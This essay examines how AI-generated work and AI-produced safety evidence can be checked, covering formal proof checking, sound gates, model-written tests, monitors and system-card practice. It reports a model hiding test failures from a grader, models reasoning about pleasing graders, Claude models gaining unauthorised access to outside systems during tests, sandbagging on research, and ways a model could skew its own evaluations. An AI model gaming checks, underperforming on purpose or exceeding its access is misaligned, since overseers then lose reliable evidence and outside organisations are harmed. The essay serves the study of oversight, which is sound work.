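The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, dates from 1859. The mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, found a proof with Claude's help and published it on 20 November 2026, only as computer code, as Maier explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (2026). The code is in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step of an argument. Nobody could have read all 17 million lines, but the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct a day later, for four reasons:

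- Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people compiled the code and got the same file of raw proof steps.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem Alpöge's code proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the raw proof. They worked on an inert copy, which malicious code in the original files could not affect.

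A checker is sound if it never accepts anything that violates its specification. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. This matters because Lean has had a soundness bug.

This argument does not depend on Claude's reliability. A weaker model would have produced more failed attempts, but a sound checker would have rejected them all.

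### What the checkers could not decide

The checkers could not check whether the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, so people had to read it and judge. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts about twenty lines that a reader must understand to trust the result, including the statements of some related theorems. The reader also relies on the Mathlib definitions those lines use.

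Even a short statement can be wrong. An example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from the mathematics blog Xena, looks like Fermat's last theorem, which concerns positive whole numbers. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, so the statement is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still compiles it, since a false statement can be well-formed.

The formal Riemann hypothesis caused a similar scare. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. The first version of the statement did not exclude that point, and two mathematicians noticed. If the assigned value had been zero, the formal hypothesis would have been trivially false, as Loeffler and Stoll acknowledge in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). The value turned out to be about −0.977, so the omission did no harm.

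Both mistakes would have made the statement too strong. People tend to notice that kind of error, because nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous. If the billing company's formal rule only bars people outside the client firm from opening its invoices, the agent can prove that its patch obeys the rule even if the patch lets the firm's sales staff read every invoice.

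Sometimes the statement is also too long to vet easily. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. According to the Xena blog, the meaning of the formal theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blogger had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones. A reader who sees only that a paper comes with Lean code might also wrongly assume that the code states the paper's main theorem. OpenAI released 290 mathematical results with Lean code in October 2026, and in about 38 of them the code does not state the main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did.

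### An untrusted generator behind a gate

Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, applies the same division of labour to safety-critical engineering. An AI system generates a design or a program, and a gate, which is a deterministic check, decides whether the work can go forward. Tan treats the generator as a black box that may produce anything. The gate's guarantee is:

gate accepts the work ⇒ the work meets the formal specification

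To claim this guarantee, the engineers need approval of the formal specification from someone with the authority to give it. They also need evidence that the gate is sound and finishes within its time limit, evidence that the specification captures the real requirement, and a plan for what happens when the gate rejects the work.

If someone has proved that the gate is sound, anyone can have written it, including the AI system whose work it checks, because the guarantee doesn't depend on the author's skill or honesty. Without a proof, the engineers have to rely on testing and review, and the author matters. An agent that misread the access rule might make the same mistake in both its patch and the gate, so the gate would miss the flaw. Tan therefore recommends separate development or independent review when nobody can prove soundness.

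A sound gate may reject good work, which costs time but not safety. It can also accept work that meets the formal specification and breaks the real requirement. Tan calls the share of accepted work with this problem γ, and uses it to compare a sound gate with the process it replaces:

change in success rate = share accepted × (old process's error rate on that work − γ)

The comparison assumes that people handle rejected work as well as they would have without the AI system. Suppose the gate accepts 80% of the billing agent's patches, and engineers would have made mistakes in 3% of those. If 1% of the accepted patches satisfy the formal rule but break the client's contract, the company ends up with 16 fewer bad patches per 1,000. If that share is 5%, it ends up with 16 more, even though the gate has worked perfectly. Tan points out that this share, γ, may be difficult or impossible to estimate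 exactly.

### A wing spar

Tan tried the framework on a structural analysis of a wing spar, the main beam inside an aircraft wing. The analysis had 17 parts, and Tan let AI-generated work through an automatic gate in only one. Established software did the structural calculations, and Tan made the remaining decisions, often with advice or drafts from AI.

Claude Opus 5.5 wrote a program to generate the spar's geometry. Claude could not see the gate's code or an engineer's reference version. The gate ran Claude's program, loaded the resulting file in a fresh process and measured features such as the outline, holes and stiffeners. The program passed all 23 checks on its first attempt. If it had failed three times, an engineer's program would have had to pass the same gate, and if that had failed too, work on this part would have stopped.

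Tan had no proof that the gate was sound, but tested it on 32 cases, including deliberately damaged versions of the reference program, and it made the expected decision each time. This is useful evidence but a weak basis for estimating how often the gate misses faults. Even if all 32 cases had been faulty and randomly chosen, they would support only a miss rate below about 9%, with 95% confidence. Tan also says that we can learn nothing about Claude's reliability from one successful attempt.

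The most instructive problem came later, in the stress analysis. Engineers calculate stress by dividing a part into small pieces, and a trustworthy result should barely change when the pieces get smaller. Tan's rule, which AI had helped to draft, allowed a change of at most 5%. It excluded the area where the spar is clamped, because Tan expected a misleading stress peak there. But another peak appeared at the opposite end, where the load enters the spar. As the pieces got smaller, the calculated stress rose from 182.6 to 246.5 megapascals, a change equal to 25.9% of the higher figure.

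The metal can withstand 469 megapascals before it permanently deforms, so the spar seemed to have plenty of margin. The software still did not pass it, because the stress figure had not settled. Tan recorded the result as a matter for engineering judgement and did not change the rule. The approved specification had left out part of the spar, but the gate did no damage because it required positive evidence before passing anything. If the rule had required only that the stress be below the limit, the spar would have passed.

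### Agents that keep trying

An agent whose patch fails a check can write another. If the check is sound, no number of attempts will get a bad patch through, but if it makes random errors, each attempt gives a bad patch another chance to pass.

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, calculate how quickly this happens. Suppose every option an agent proposes is unsafe, and a check wrongly accepts each one with probability α. If the errors are independent, the check rejects all n options with probability (1 − α)ⁿ. The chance that it accepts at least one is therefore:

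1 − (1 − α)ⁿ

If a check has a 5% error rate and its errors are independent, at least one unsafe option gets through 40% of the time after ten tries and 92% of the time after 50. This can happen even if the agent isn't malicious, as long as it keeps trying. If the check makes the same error on every option, extra tries add no risk. Without any assumption about how the errors are related, the chance after n tries with error rate α could be as high as nα, up to a maximum of one.

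For the billing company, this means a reviewer with a miss rate of 0.1 doesn't necessarily provide a risk reduction factor of ten. If the agent can submit five flawed versions of a patch and the reviewer's errors are independent, at least one version gets through 41% of the time, and the factor falls to 2.4.

Wan and colleagues show what a check needs in order to protect against any generator. Let A be the set of actions the gate would allow, and let V be the set of actions that are safe in the actual situation and leave a working fallback available. The gate's approved set is sound if it contains no unsafe action:

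A ⊆ V

Wan and colleagues prove that, with the worst possible generator, the chance of carrying out an unsafe proposal equals the chance that the approved set contains an unsafe action. Such a generator knows the approved set and proposes an unsafe action from it whenever there is one. A low error rate for each action is not enough, because the agent chooses which action to propose.

The result also requires that the agent cannot bypass the gate, and that the gate blocks any action outside the approved set and switches to a fallback. Over many decisions, the chance of harm is at most the chance that the approved set is unsound at each decision, summed over all decisions, plus the chance that the underlying safety design, including the fallback, fails.

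If these conditions hold, the company can replace the agent with a new version, or even a hostile one, without redoing this part of the safety case. A worse agent will trigger the fallback more often but can't raise the limit on risk. A model that reviews patches doesn't provide the same assurance, because its miss rate depends on which agent wrote them.

Some gates fail because they lack information. Suppose an access filter can see that a user works for the client firm but not what job the user does. Accountants and sales staff look the same to the filter, so it has to treat them alike. Wan and colleagues express the limit as:

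α + β + δ ≥ 1

Here α is the chance that the gate allows the action when it is unsafe, and β is the chance that it blocks the action when it is safe. The third term, δ, measures how well the gate's information separates the two situations, from zero (not at all) to one (perfectly). For the access filter, δ is zero, so if it lets sales staff through at most 1% of the time, it must block accountants at least 99% of the time. Even a better programmer couldn't fix this without more information, such as a current staff list.

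### Objections but not permissions

A model can safely help such a gate by removing actions from a sound approved set, because every action that remains was already approved. If A is the approved set and V is the set of valid actions, then A ⊆ V implies A ∩ M ⊆ V for any set M that the model suggests. But if the company lets the model waive a check by reporting high confidence, an unreliable or hostile model can do so every time. Wan and colleagues use these two cases to illustrate when a gate may depend on a generator's output.

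This suggests a one-way rule under which the model may add objections but not grant permissions. Suppose the billing company's tests miss 10% of flawed patches. If the model may only reject patches that passed, the final miss rate will be 10% or lower, however bad the model is. If the model may also approve patches that failed, and it approves 40% of the flawed ones, the miss rate rises to 46% (10% plus 40% of the other 90%).

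The company can follow this one-way rule without measuring how the model's errors relate to the agent's, so the rule is well suited to help that the company uses but doesn't count as reducing risk further. It needs that measurement only if it wants to count the objections that way.

The rule still has drawbacks. If a model objects to 5% of sound patches, a company with 1,000 sound patches a month has to resolve 50 false alarms. Staff may start to dismiss the objections or switch off the model. A model that can veto anything can also influence what gets through, by rejecting every acceptable option but one.

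Blocking a patch can also be unsafe. The billing agent started work because customers could read one another's invoices, and they can keep doing so while a good patch waits for approval. The company needs a fallback, such as taking the invoice page offline, before it can treat an objection as harmless.

The same rule can govern an agent that maintains the company's tests and filters. The agent may add tests but not delete or weaken them, and it may add rules that block commands but may not add exceptions. To enforce this, ordinary software has to check what a change does, not just whether it is an addition. For example, if a filter applies the first rule that matches, a new rule at the top can permit a command that an older rule would have blocked.

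### What a safety layer may take from the system it guards

The one-way rule can make a system too cautious to be useful. In a self-driving car with a Simplex design, for example, a complex system drives while a simpler safety layer monitors it and takes over when necessary. One such layer uses laser measurements to look for obstacles. Engineers can prove that it will detect an obstacle of height y at distance x whenever y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the software. But the layer has no information about where the lanes are, so it may brake for an object in the next lane.

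Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, let the safety layer use the driving system's estimate of the lanes. This breaks the one-way rule, since the estimate can persuade the safety layer to ignore an obstacle. Bansal and colleagues work out when the original guarantee nevertheless survives, by tracing how information flows through the car's software:

- The safety layer may use an output that is independent of the function it guards, meaning that neither feeds into the other. Lane detection qualifies when the guarded function is obstacle detection.
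- It may not use an output that feeds into the guarded function, because one error could then mislead both the function and its safeguard.
- Bansal and colleagues also exclude outputs that depend on the guarded function. These would create a loop that their analysis does not cover.

With lane detection, the safety layer still prevents a collision if obstacle detection alone fails. If both fail, the car is worse off than with the original safety layer. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane error causes a system failure by itself, f₂ the chance that an obstacle error does so if nothing stops it, and f₃ the chance that the lane error misleads the safety layer. The chance of failure when both functions are wrong is then:

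| Design | Chance of failure | Example: f₁ = 0.2, f₂ = f₃ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original safety layer | f₁ | 0.2 |
| Safety layer that uses lane estimates | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 0.4 |
| No safety layer | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 0.6 |

Bansal and colleagues accept this extra risk because a car that misjudges its lane is already in danger. But their definition of independence covers only the flow of information from one function to the other. In their test system, a single neural network estimates both lanes and obstacles from the same sensors, so a shared fault could affect both. The theorem doesn't establish how often that happens, so anyone making a safety case would have to measure it.

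### Tests that repeat the bug

Few companies can prove that their billing software is correct, so most rely on tests. A test supplies an input and compares the result with an expected one. It can miss a flaw if its input doesn't trigger the flaw or if the expected result is wrong.

Models often take the expected result from the code they are testing. In *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026), models wrote both programs and tests, and faults in the programs often reappeared in the tests. Tests that a model wrote after faulty code detected only 14% of faults, significantly fewer than independently written tests did. A check that catches 14% of faults has a risk reduction factor of about 1.2.

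Better models don't necessarily avoid the problem. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) compared tests that models wrote from buggy code with tests they wrote from the corrected version. Models that wrote more effective tests from correct code also tended to write more misguided tests from buggy code, with a correlation of 0.90. Part of this may be because some models write more tests, but the correlation was still 0.72 when measured with proportions instead of counts. The study concludes that earlier evaluations, which gave models only correct code, probably overestimated how well models find bugs.

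Coverage, the proportion of the code that the tests run, is a common measure of test quality, but it can hide the problem. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found only a weak relationship between coverage and bug detection when models wrote tests from buggy code. The billing agent's tests could run every line of its patch and still pass when the wrong people have access.

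*How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) reports that tests caught more faults when the model based their expected results on a plain-language specification, but the tests were still unreliable. The study concludes that people need to check the expected results.

### Producers that optimise against their own tests

Coding agents usually run their tests, fix what fails and try again. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, argue that the tests then act as a reward, since passing them ends the job. Many more programs pass a limited set of tests than meet the full specification, and the agent has no incentive to tell the two apart. Sion and April measure the difference with tests the agent has never seen:

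evaluation gap = chance of passing visible tests − chance of passing hidden tests

In some research, coding agents passed nearly all the visible tests on large tasks but failed hidden ones, sometimes because a program had memorised the test inputs. An agent's own tests can also repeat its misreading of the specification, or leave out behaviour the agent didn't think to test.

Sion and April's own experiment provides evidence only of omissions. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services, such as a room-booking system, and wrote tests for them. Other sessions then wrote their own tests. The study compared the tests using 46 planted faults, each a small change to a correct program, and ran the whole procedure five times.

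| Author of the tests | What the author could see | Faults caught | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The session that built the program | Specification, visible tests and its own code | 85.1% | 6.7 |
| Fresh session of the same model | Specification only | 90.6% | 10.6 |
| Fresh session of the same model | Specification and code | 93.7% | 15.9 |
| Fresh session of the same model | Specification first, then code | 95.4% | 21.7 |
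| GPT-5.5 | Specification first, then code | 85.1% | 6.7 |

The fresh sessions did better mainly because they tested details that the builder had implemented correctly but left untested. For example, the builder made sure that a repeated payment request from the same user would not create a second payment, even in a new session. But its tests didn't cover that case, so they missed a planted fault that broke this protection.

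A company should not copy these factors into a safety case. All of Claude's programs passed the hidden tests, so the experiment couldn't measure how often Claude's tests accept its own mistakes. Konstantinou's 14% comes closer to measuring that, but it comes from different models and tasks. Most of the planted faults were also easy, since the builder caught 34 of the 46 as often as the fresh session that saw the specification before the code. The poorer result for GPT-5.5 comes from a single pair of models and may reflect ability as much as origin.

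The fresh sessions also found gaps in the specification. Sion and April had deliberately left five points open in one service, such as whether an empty payment identifier was valid. Sessions that worked from the specification alone raised two of the five in most runs, while the builder never raised any. No session asked whether an administrator may read everyone's documents, although that question matters for access control.

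When a single failed test was enough to block a release, the independent tests written by the fresh session that saw the specification and then the code blocked correct programs in 14 of 15 cases. This was partly because the software that ran the tests couldn't handle one common format and reported tests in that format as failures. After Sion and April fixed this, the number fell to eight. They found the defect because the builder had objected to the supposed failures. An agent should therefore be able to dispute a check, as long as somebody else decides whether the objection is right.

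### Filters and monitors

The billing agent could also write a filter to keep itself away from the live database, for example by blocking every command that contains the database's name. This filter would work in an ordinary test, but a script that used the server's numeric address would get through. The company could instead configure the database to reject the agent's account. The company could then check a single permission setting instead of guessing every way a command might reach the database.

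If engineers try 100 forbidden commands and an agent-written filter blocks them all, they have some evidence against accidental gaps. But an agent that left a gap on purpose would know exactly which command to use, like the worst-case generator in Wan's theorem. The company should not count on an agent's filter to prevent deliberate misconduct by the same agent unless it can establish that the filter has no gaps, for example by proving it sound or, if it is a very short program, by having experts read it.

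Some monitors need a model to decide which actions to flag, and an agent might write the instructions for another model to do this. Ordinary software may start the monitor and enforce its verdicts, but the verdicts still come from a model. The company has to measure the monitor's miss rate as it would for any other model reviewer, including the effects of any origins the monitor shares with the agent.

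### Keeping the check out of the author's control

When nobody can prove that a check is sound, the company can still limit how much depends on its author. Several precautions follow from these experiments:

- Write the tests before the code, or have a fresh session write them from the specification without seeing the code. The tests then can't copy their expected results from a faulty program.
- Keep some tests hidden from the agent. When one fails, Sion and April recommend giving the agent an example of the failure but not the test itself.
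- Plant faults in sound patches and count how many the tests catch. Include faults based on mistakes that the agent has made before.
- Run the checks in a system that the agent can't edit, configure or skip. A test that cannot run should produce an error, not a pass or an ordinary failure.
- Record every attempt and limit the number of retries, unless the check is sound.

None of these precautions corrects a specification that everyone has misunderstood. Sion and April propose that a person approve a "verification contract" before the agent starts. The contract lists what the program must do, what evidence would show that it does, and which questions are still open. For the billing patch, it might require that no request from a client's sales staff returns an invoice, and list as an open question whether the client's outside auditors count as accountants. An agent can draft the contract,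 but someone who knows the client has to answer the questions. Reading the contract takes far less time than reading the code, because its length depends on the number of requirements.

An approved specification can still be wrong, as the wing spar showed, so the approver needs a way to look for mistakes. Artificial Wasteland demonstrates a useful one on the Riemann hypothesis, removing one condition at a time from the formal statement and working out what changes. The billing company could do the same with its access rule. If it removes the condition that a user must be an accountant, the list of people who can open an invoice should get longer. If it doesn't, either the condition has no effect or the test data includes nobody the condition would exclude.

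## Safety evidence that the system produced about itself

The billing company may give its agent access to the payment system, and the safety case depends on how well a reviewer catches the agent's permission flaws. Engineers plant 300 such flaws in old patches. The reviewer catches 240 and misses 30, and the testing program crashes on the other 30. If the company counts the crashes as misses, the reviewer has a miss rate of 20% and a risk reduction factor of five. The agent then debugs the testing program so that it skips any patch that makes it crash. The reviewer works no better than before, but it now seems to have caught 240 of 270 flaws, which raises the factor to nine.

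A safeguard acts while a system is in use. The testing program stops no bad patches itself, but its results determine how much credit the reviewer gets, and an error in it can affect every safeguard it measures. Suppose three safeguards each miss 20% of flaws and fail independently, so that together they reduce risk by a factor of 125. If one faulty grader scores all three and records half of their misses as catches, each seems to miss only 10%, and the company claims a factor of 1,000, which is eight times too high. If one safeguard's actual miss rate had doubled instead, the claimed factor would have been only twice too high.

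### Where a model can enter

The agent in this example was only fixing a bug. A model that was biased in its own favour, or had the goal of passing, could affect the evidence at any stage. In the table, "transcript" means the record of what a model wrote and did.

| Stage | What a biased or dishonest model could change | How an outsider could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing evaluations | Leave out situations it handles badly, or make tests easy to recognise | Write a second set of tests without seeing the first and compare the results |
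| Running and debugging them | Drop failed runs, change a time limit or alter the scoring | Rerun a sample with separate software and count the missing runs |
| Grading transcripts | Pass bad behaviour, especially its own | Mix in transcripts with known failures |
| Summarising results | Omit the worst case or soften its description | Read transcripts chosen at random and compare them with the summary |
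| Drafting the safety case | Leave out a failure mode or choose a convenient threshold | List the failure modes before reading the draft |
| Searching for weaknesses | Raise small problems and pass over a large one | Plant a serious error in the draft and see whether the model finds it |

Nearly all of these checks require the raw records or the ability to run new tests. A reader with only the published report can do little more than look for gaps in it.

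### Claude Opus 4.6 and its own tests

A system card is a developer's public report on a model's abilities, tests and risks. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic confirms that it used the model extensively to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure, analyse results and fix problems under time pressure. It warns that a misaligned model, one with goals its developer did not intend, "could influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities". Anthropic adds that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

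Anthropic did not consider the risk significant for Opus 4.6 because it thought its current training methods were unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in the model. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated* objects that Anthropic acknowledges the circularity without resolving it. The objection is strongest against the lack of evidence, which is reassuring only to the extent that the tests could have detected such goals.

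The tests in question probably mattered less for one important decision, which was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher. The model did so well on the automated tests of AI research that they could no longer rule this out, so any tampering to make it seem less capable would have failed. Anthropic relied mainly on staff impressions, including a survey in which none of 16 people thought the model could do such a job. But evidence that is independent of the model can still be weak, as METR's complaint about the small survey in Anthropic's February risk report illustrates.

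The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained in *Claude Opus 4.6* that most of the model's system card consisted of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on the same model describes more supervision in some places. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from the most important settings. They chose a substantial minority of these at random, by text search or by other methods that didn't rely on a model's scores. This matters because reviewers who read only the transcripts a grader flags can't find the problems it misses. The researchers found few important problems that had been missed and no sign of deliberate tampering. But they read only a handful of transcripts from SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a hidden task while appearing to work only on its assigned one.

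Claude also supplied evidence about the training of its own model family. To support the claim that training did not reward power-seeking, Anthropic had Opus 4.5 rate how likely each training task was to reward it, on a scale from 0 to 100. The grader failed to run on a small minority of tasks, and none of the others scored above 18. Like the billing company's skipped patches, the ungraded tasks are unknowns, not passes. An outsider could check what a score of 18 means by having the grader rate a task that plainly rewards power-seeking.

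Anthropic's figures for its internal monitor show another way that evidence can overstate protection. Opus 4.5 monitored a sample of staff's work with Claude's coding agent. It caught 91% of 187 simulated attacks in which an older Claude model had generated part of the record, for a risk reduction factor of about 11. In use, it raised about 10,000 alarms a week, and Anthropic relied on a second model, Sonnet 4.5, to filter out common false alarms, but had not tested this filter. If the filter wrongly discarded one real attack in five, the two models together would catch 73%, and the factor would fall to 3.7. The factor also applies only to the sampled work.

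### What later cards describe

For Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, Opus 4.7 summarised several hundred thousand transcripts from the new model's training and rated how concerning each summary was. Researchers then read the summaries and related transcripts. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, the most notable finding was that Opus 4.8 sometimes reasoned about what would please a grader, even where that differed from what the task required. This happened in about one training episode in 1,000. Opus 4.7 evidently did not hide everything unflattering about its successor, but we can't tell from this finding how much it missed. A person reading at random would need about 3,000 transcripts for a 95% chance of seeing one such episode, so testing for misses by planting known cases takes much less work.

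In one session, Opus 4.8 interfered directly with a grader, a language model that was checking whether it had finished a task. The grader received only the last 400 kilobytes of the record, and it kept sending the work back because tests were failing. Opus 4.8 opened the script behind the messages and concluded that the grader was wrong. It then decided to stop writing the word "failed" and to produce enough clean output to push the old failures out of the grader's view. Anthropic's monitoring caught this and found such behaviour very rare. Opus 4.8 was only trying to finish a task and didn't need a long-term plan to corrupt the evidence. A grader that ran the tests itself, from a script Opus 4.8 could not open, would have been harder to fool.

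Anthropic also had Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, look for weaknesses in the sections of the Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 cards that assess whether each model behaves as intended. Mythos Preview could read many of the staff's internal discussions, and Anthropic asked it whether the drafts misrepresented them or left out important concerns. *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* (2026) quotes Mythos Preview's review of the Opus 4.7 draft, which called the draft fair but noted that some summary points were milder than the detailed text and that the authors had worked under time pressure. In its review of the Opus 4.8 draft, Mythos Preview pointed out that no evaluation specifically tested whether the model games its training. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements.

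People can check criticisms like these, whoever makes them, but the favourable verdicts deserve less weight. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview, unless told to avoid discussion of earlier reviews, came across its review of Opus 4.7 and wrote a very similar one for Opus 4.8. Two favourable reviews from the same model are therefore weaker evidence than two independent ones. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes a similar point about the whole card, arguing that the card's evaluators come largely from one model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

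### Searches that come back incomplete

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts with an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Anthropic discovered the gap in August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, and then found a fourth incident, which dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

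The incident took place before Anthropic published the Opus 4.6 card, but nobody at the company had found it. It should have been part of the evidence Anthropic used to judge the model, though it doesn't prove that the model had dangerous goals. Nothing suggests that the searching agent hid anything. The omission came to light only after somebody prepared the records for an outsider.

In a September system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incidents were disclosed.

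Anthropic relied on a model again when it found that a setting meant for internal use had switched off its bioweapon filters for outside contractors, along with the logging that would have revealed the problem. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Claude Sonnet 5 then read every message people had sent in the affected period and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, or about one chat in 111,000. The count helps in deciding what to investigate, but it can't be used to estimate how many dangerous chats Sonnet 5 missed. Dangerous chats this rare can't be counted by having people read a random sample. People could instead hide known dangerous messages among the real ones and count how many the model flags.

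### The quarantine rule

A developer could respond by refusing to use any evaluation material that the evaluated system has touched. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) arrive at such a rule in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They studied a hypothetical AI company, based on public documents, whose coding agent works on the company's own code. One of their methods, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, treats accidents as failures of control, not only of parts. The analyst lists the losses the company can't accept, then the system states that could lead to them, and turns each state into rules for avoiding or escaping it.

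One of the eight hazardous states they list is that the evaluated system has influenced the safety criteria, monitoring tools or training data. They derive three rules from it:

- The company must establish and maintain this material independently of the system.
- If the system has influenced or generated any of it, the company must detect this and quarantine the affected material until it can re-establish it from independent sources.
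- If the company has made safety decisions with such material and losses have followed, it must find every assessment that used it, throw out the conclusions, evaluate the system again and correct the decisions.

Under the quarantine rule, nobody has to find an error before setting the material aside. This is sensible because a test that leaves out a model's weak points looks like any other test.

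Taken literally, though, the rule is barely workable at a company like Anthropic. Benzinga (2026) reports that by August 2026 Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its production codebases. If the evaluation software is similar, quarantine would remove most of it. Carlucci and colleagues describe how the influence can also build up without anyone deciding to allow it, a process they call codebase saturation. Code that an agent wrote last month becomes part of what it reads this month, and over time the tests, documentation and reviewers' sense of what is normal come to reflect its judgement. Having people approve each change only partly solves this, because the agent's explanation arrives with the code, and even a careful reviewer may confirm the explanation instead of judging the code.

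A company could apply the rule to the small core of material that determines the verdict. For the billing agent, the core might be the 300 planted flaws, the correct answer for each, the passing score and the short script that counts the results. People who know the clients' contracts could write these without the agent's help. The agent could still build the software that runs the tests, as long as the script reports an error whenever fewer than 300 results come back. Similarly, with the Riemann hypothesis, people vetted a short statement and left the rest to the proof checkers. Behavioural tests are harder to reduce to a small core, because people can disagree about whether a transcript shows deception.

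The rule's wording also leaves a gap because it covers only the system being evaluated. Opus 4.7 could grade Opus 4.8 without breaking the rule, even though both come from the same developer and may share many weaknesses. A company has to decide what counts as an independent source, and the measurements of shared errors between models give it little reason to accept a closely related model without testing it.

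Carlucci and colleagues had no operational data with which to test the rule or rank it against others. In their own study, they used a language model to generate about 250 ways in which control could fail, and another session to group them into about 30. They warn that this may have skewed which scenarios they considered, and treat the list as a possibly incomplete set of candidates.

### Four kinds of safety argument

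The damage that AI-produced evidence can do depends on the argument it supports. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, distinguish four kinds:

- **Inability:** The system could not cause a catastrophe even without restrictions.
- **Control:** The system might be able to cause one if it were unrestricted, but the measures around it prevent this.
- **Trustworthiness:** The system could cause a catastrophe but will not, because it reliably behaves as its developers intend.
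- **Deference:** AI advisors judge the system to be safe, and they are at least as credible as human decision-makers.

An inability argument fails if a model has lowered its own scores, and a control argument fails if a model has inflated the monitor's catch rate. People can still inspect the tests in both cases, but in a deference argument the evidence is the AI advisor's verdict. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to move from inability arguments toward deference arguments as AI systems improve, until the systems are too complex for people to judge without such advice.

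One of the two premises of deference is that the advisors can judge safety at least as reliably as people can. A developer can test this on models with known faults. Anthropic gave ten versions of an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, instructions that produced odd behaviour. An automated auditor identified the problem in seven of them without human help. With ten cases, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. One of the three models it got wrong was quietly holding back on research. That behaviour could be mistaken for a lack of ability, and it is the kind of fault a developer making a safety case most needs to detect.

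These tests are scored against known answers, but there is no known answer to whether a new model will cause a catastrophe. Comparing the system's accuracy with a human expert's can also mislead. A system that is right slightly more often may still be the worse choice if every copy of it makes the same mistake about every new model, whereas a panel of experts would at least disagree.

The other premise is that the advisors consistently give their best judgement, but Anthropic has some evidence that this can depend on the situation. When its researchers suppressed Opus 4.7's internal representations of being tested, the model became more deceptive. The increase was modest, though slightly larger than in earlier models, and Anthropic concluded that some of the model's apparent honesty may depend on circumstances that resemble a test. A developer that asks an advisor about a real release relies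 on its honesty outside a test.

Clymer and colleagues say that developers must first make a trustworthiness argument to establish the advisor's credibility. They expect that showing a model is not just pretending to be well behaved will require fundamental research advances. Deference therefore moves the problem of establishing trust from the new model to the advisor. A developer could choose an older, weaker advisor that is better understood, but it would be less able to judge a stronger model.

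AI systems would need less trust to help write what Clymer and colleagues call a risk case, in which outside experts argue that the system is dangerous and evaluators weigh this against the developer's safety case. They take the idea from Charles Haddon-Cave, who proposed it after examining the crash of a British military aircraft, the Nimrod. An AI system in this role can add objections but can't approve anything, so its mistakes mostly waste the evaluators' time. The evaluators still can't treat a short list of objections as evidence that the system is safe.

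### Trust passed from one model to the next

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), Joe Carlsmith argues for using AI labour in evaluation anyway. Carlsmith lists three things that AI labour can strengthen: safety research, risk evaluation (the ability to track and forecast how dangerous AI development is), and the ability to hold development back when necessary. AI already speeds up the creation of new models, so evaluation is likely to fall behind if only people may do it.

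That is a strong reason to use the help, but it doesn't establish how far to trust that help. Opus 4.5 graded tests of Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.7 summarised the training of Opus 4.8. Suppose each trustworthy model has a 98% chance of being followed by another trustworthy model, and an untrustworthy one always approves its successor. After ten generations, the latest model has an 82% chance of being trustworthy if the first certainly was, and a 49% chance if the first had only a 60% chance. In either case, every model in the chain might have received a good report. Somebody has to check the first model, and preferably some of the later ones, by means that don't depend on other models in the chain.

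Anthropic trusts Opus 4.5 as a grader mainly because people spent dozens of hours reviewing the model's output, and also because it has behaved well in real use. Anthropic concedes that a model could behave well for months only to avoid being caught, though it considers this very unlikely. It also limits how far one model's record counts as evidence about the next. For example, it doesn't expect the report's reasoning to hold for a new model that receives five times as much reinforcement learning as its predecessor.

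### Assessors from outside

People outside the company can provide a starting point that doesn't depend on the developer's judgement. In response to the Opus 4.6 disclosure, Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight" and called for independent evaluators with real authority.

Anthropic had already given outsiders a limited role in reviewing its risk reports. For a pilot report in 2025, it showed METR and an internal review team unpublished evidence. Both endorsed its estimate of the risk but doubted some of the arguments and evidence. METR also saw non-public material for its critical review of the February 2026 report. It published the original review and an updated one, and explained the differences.

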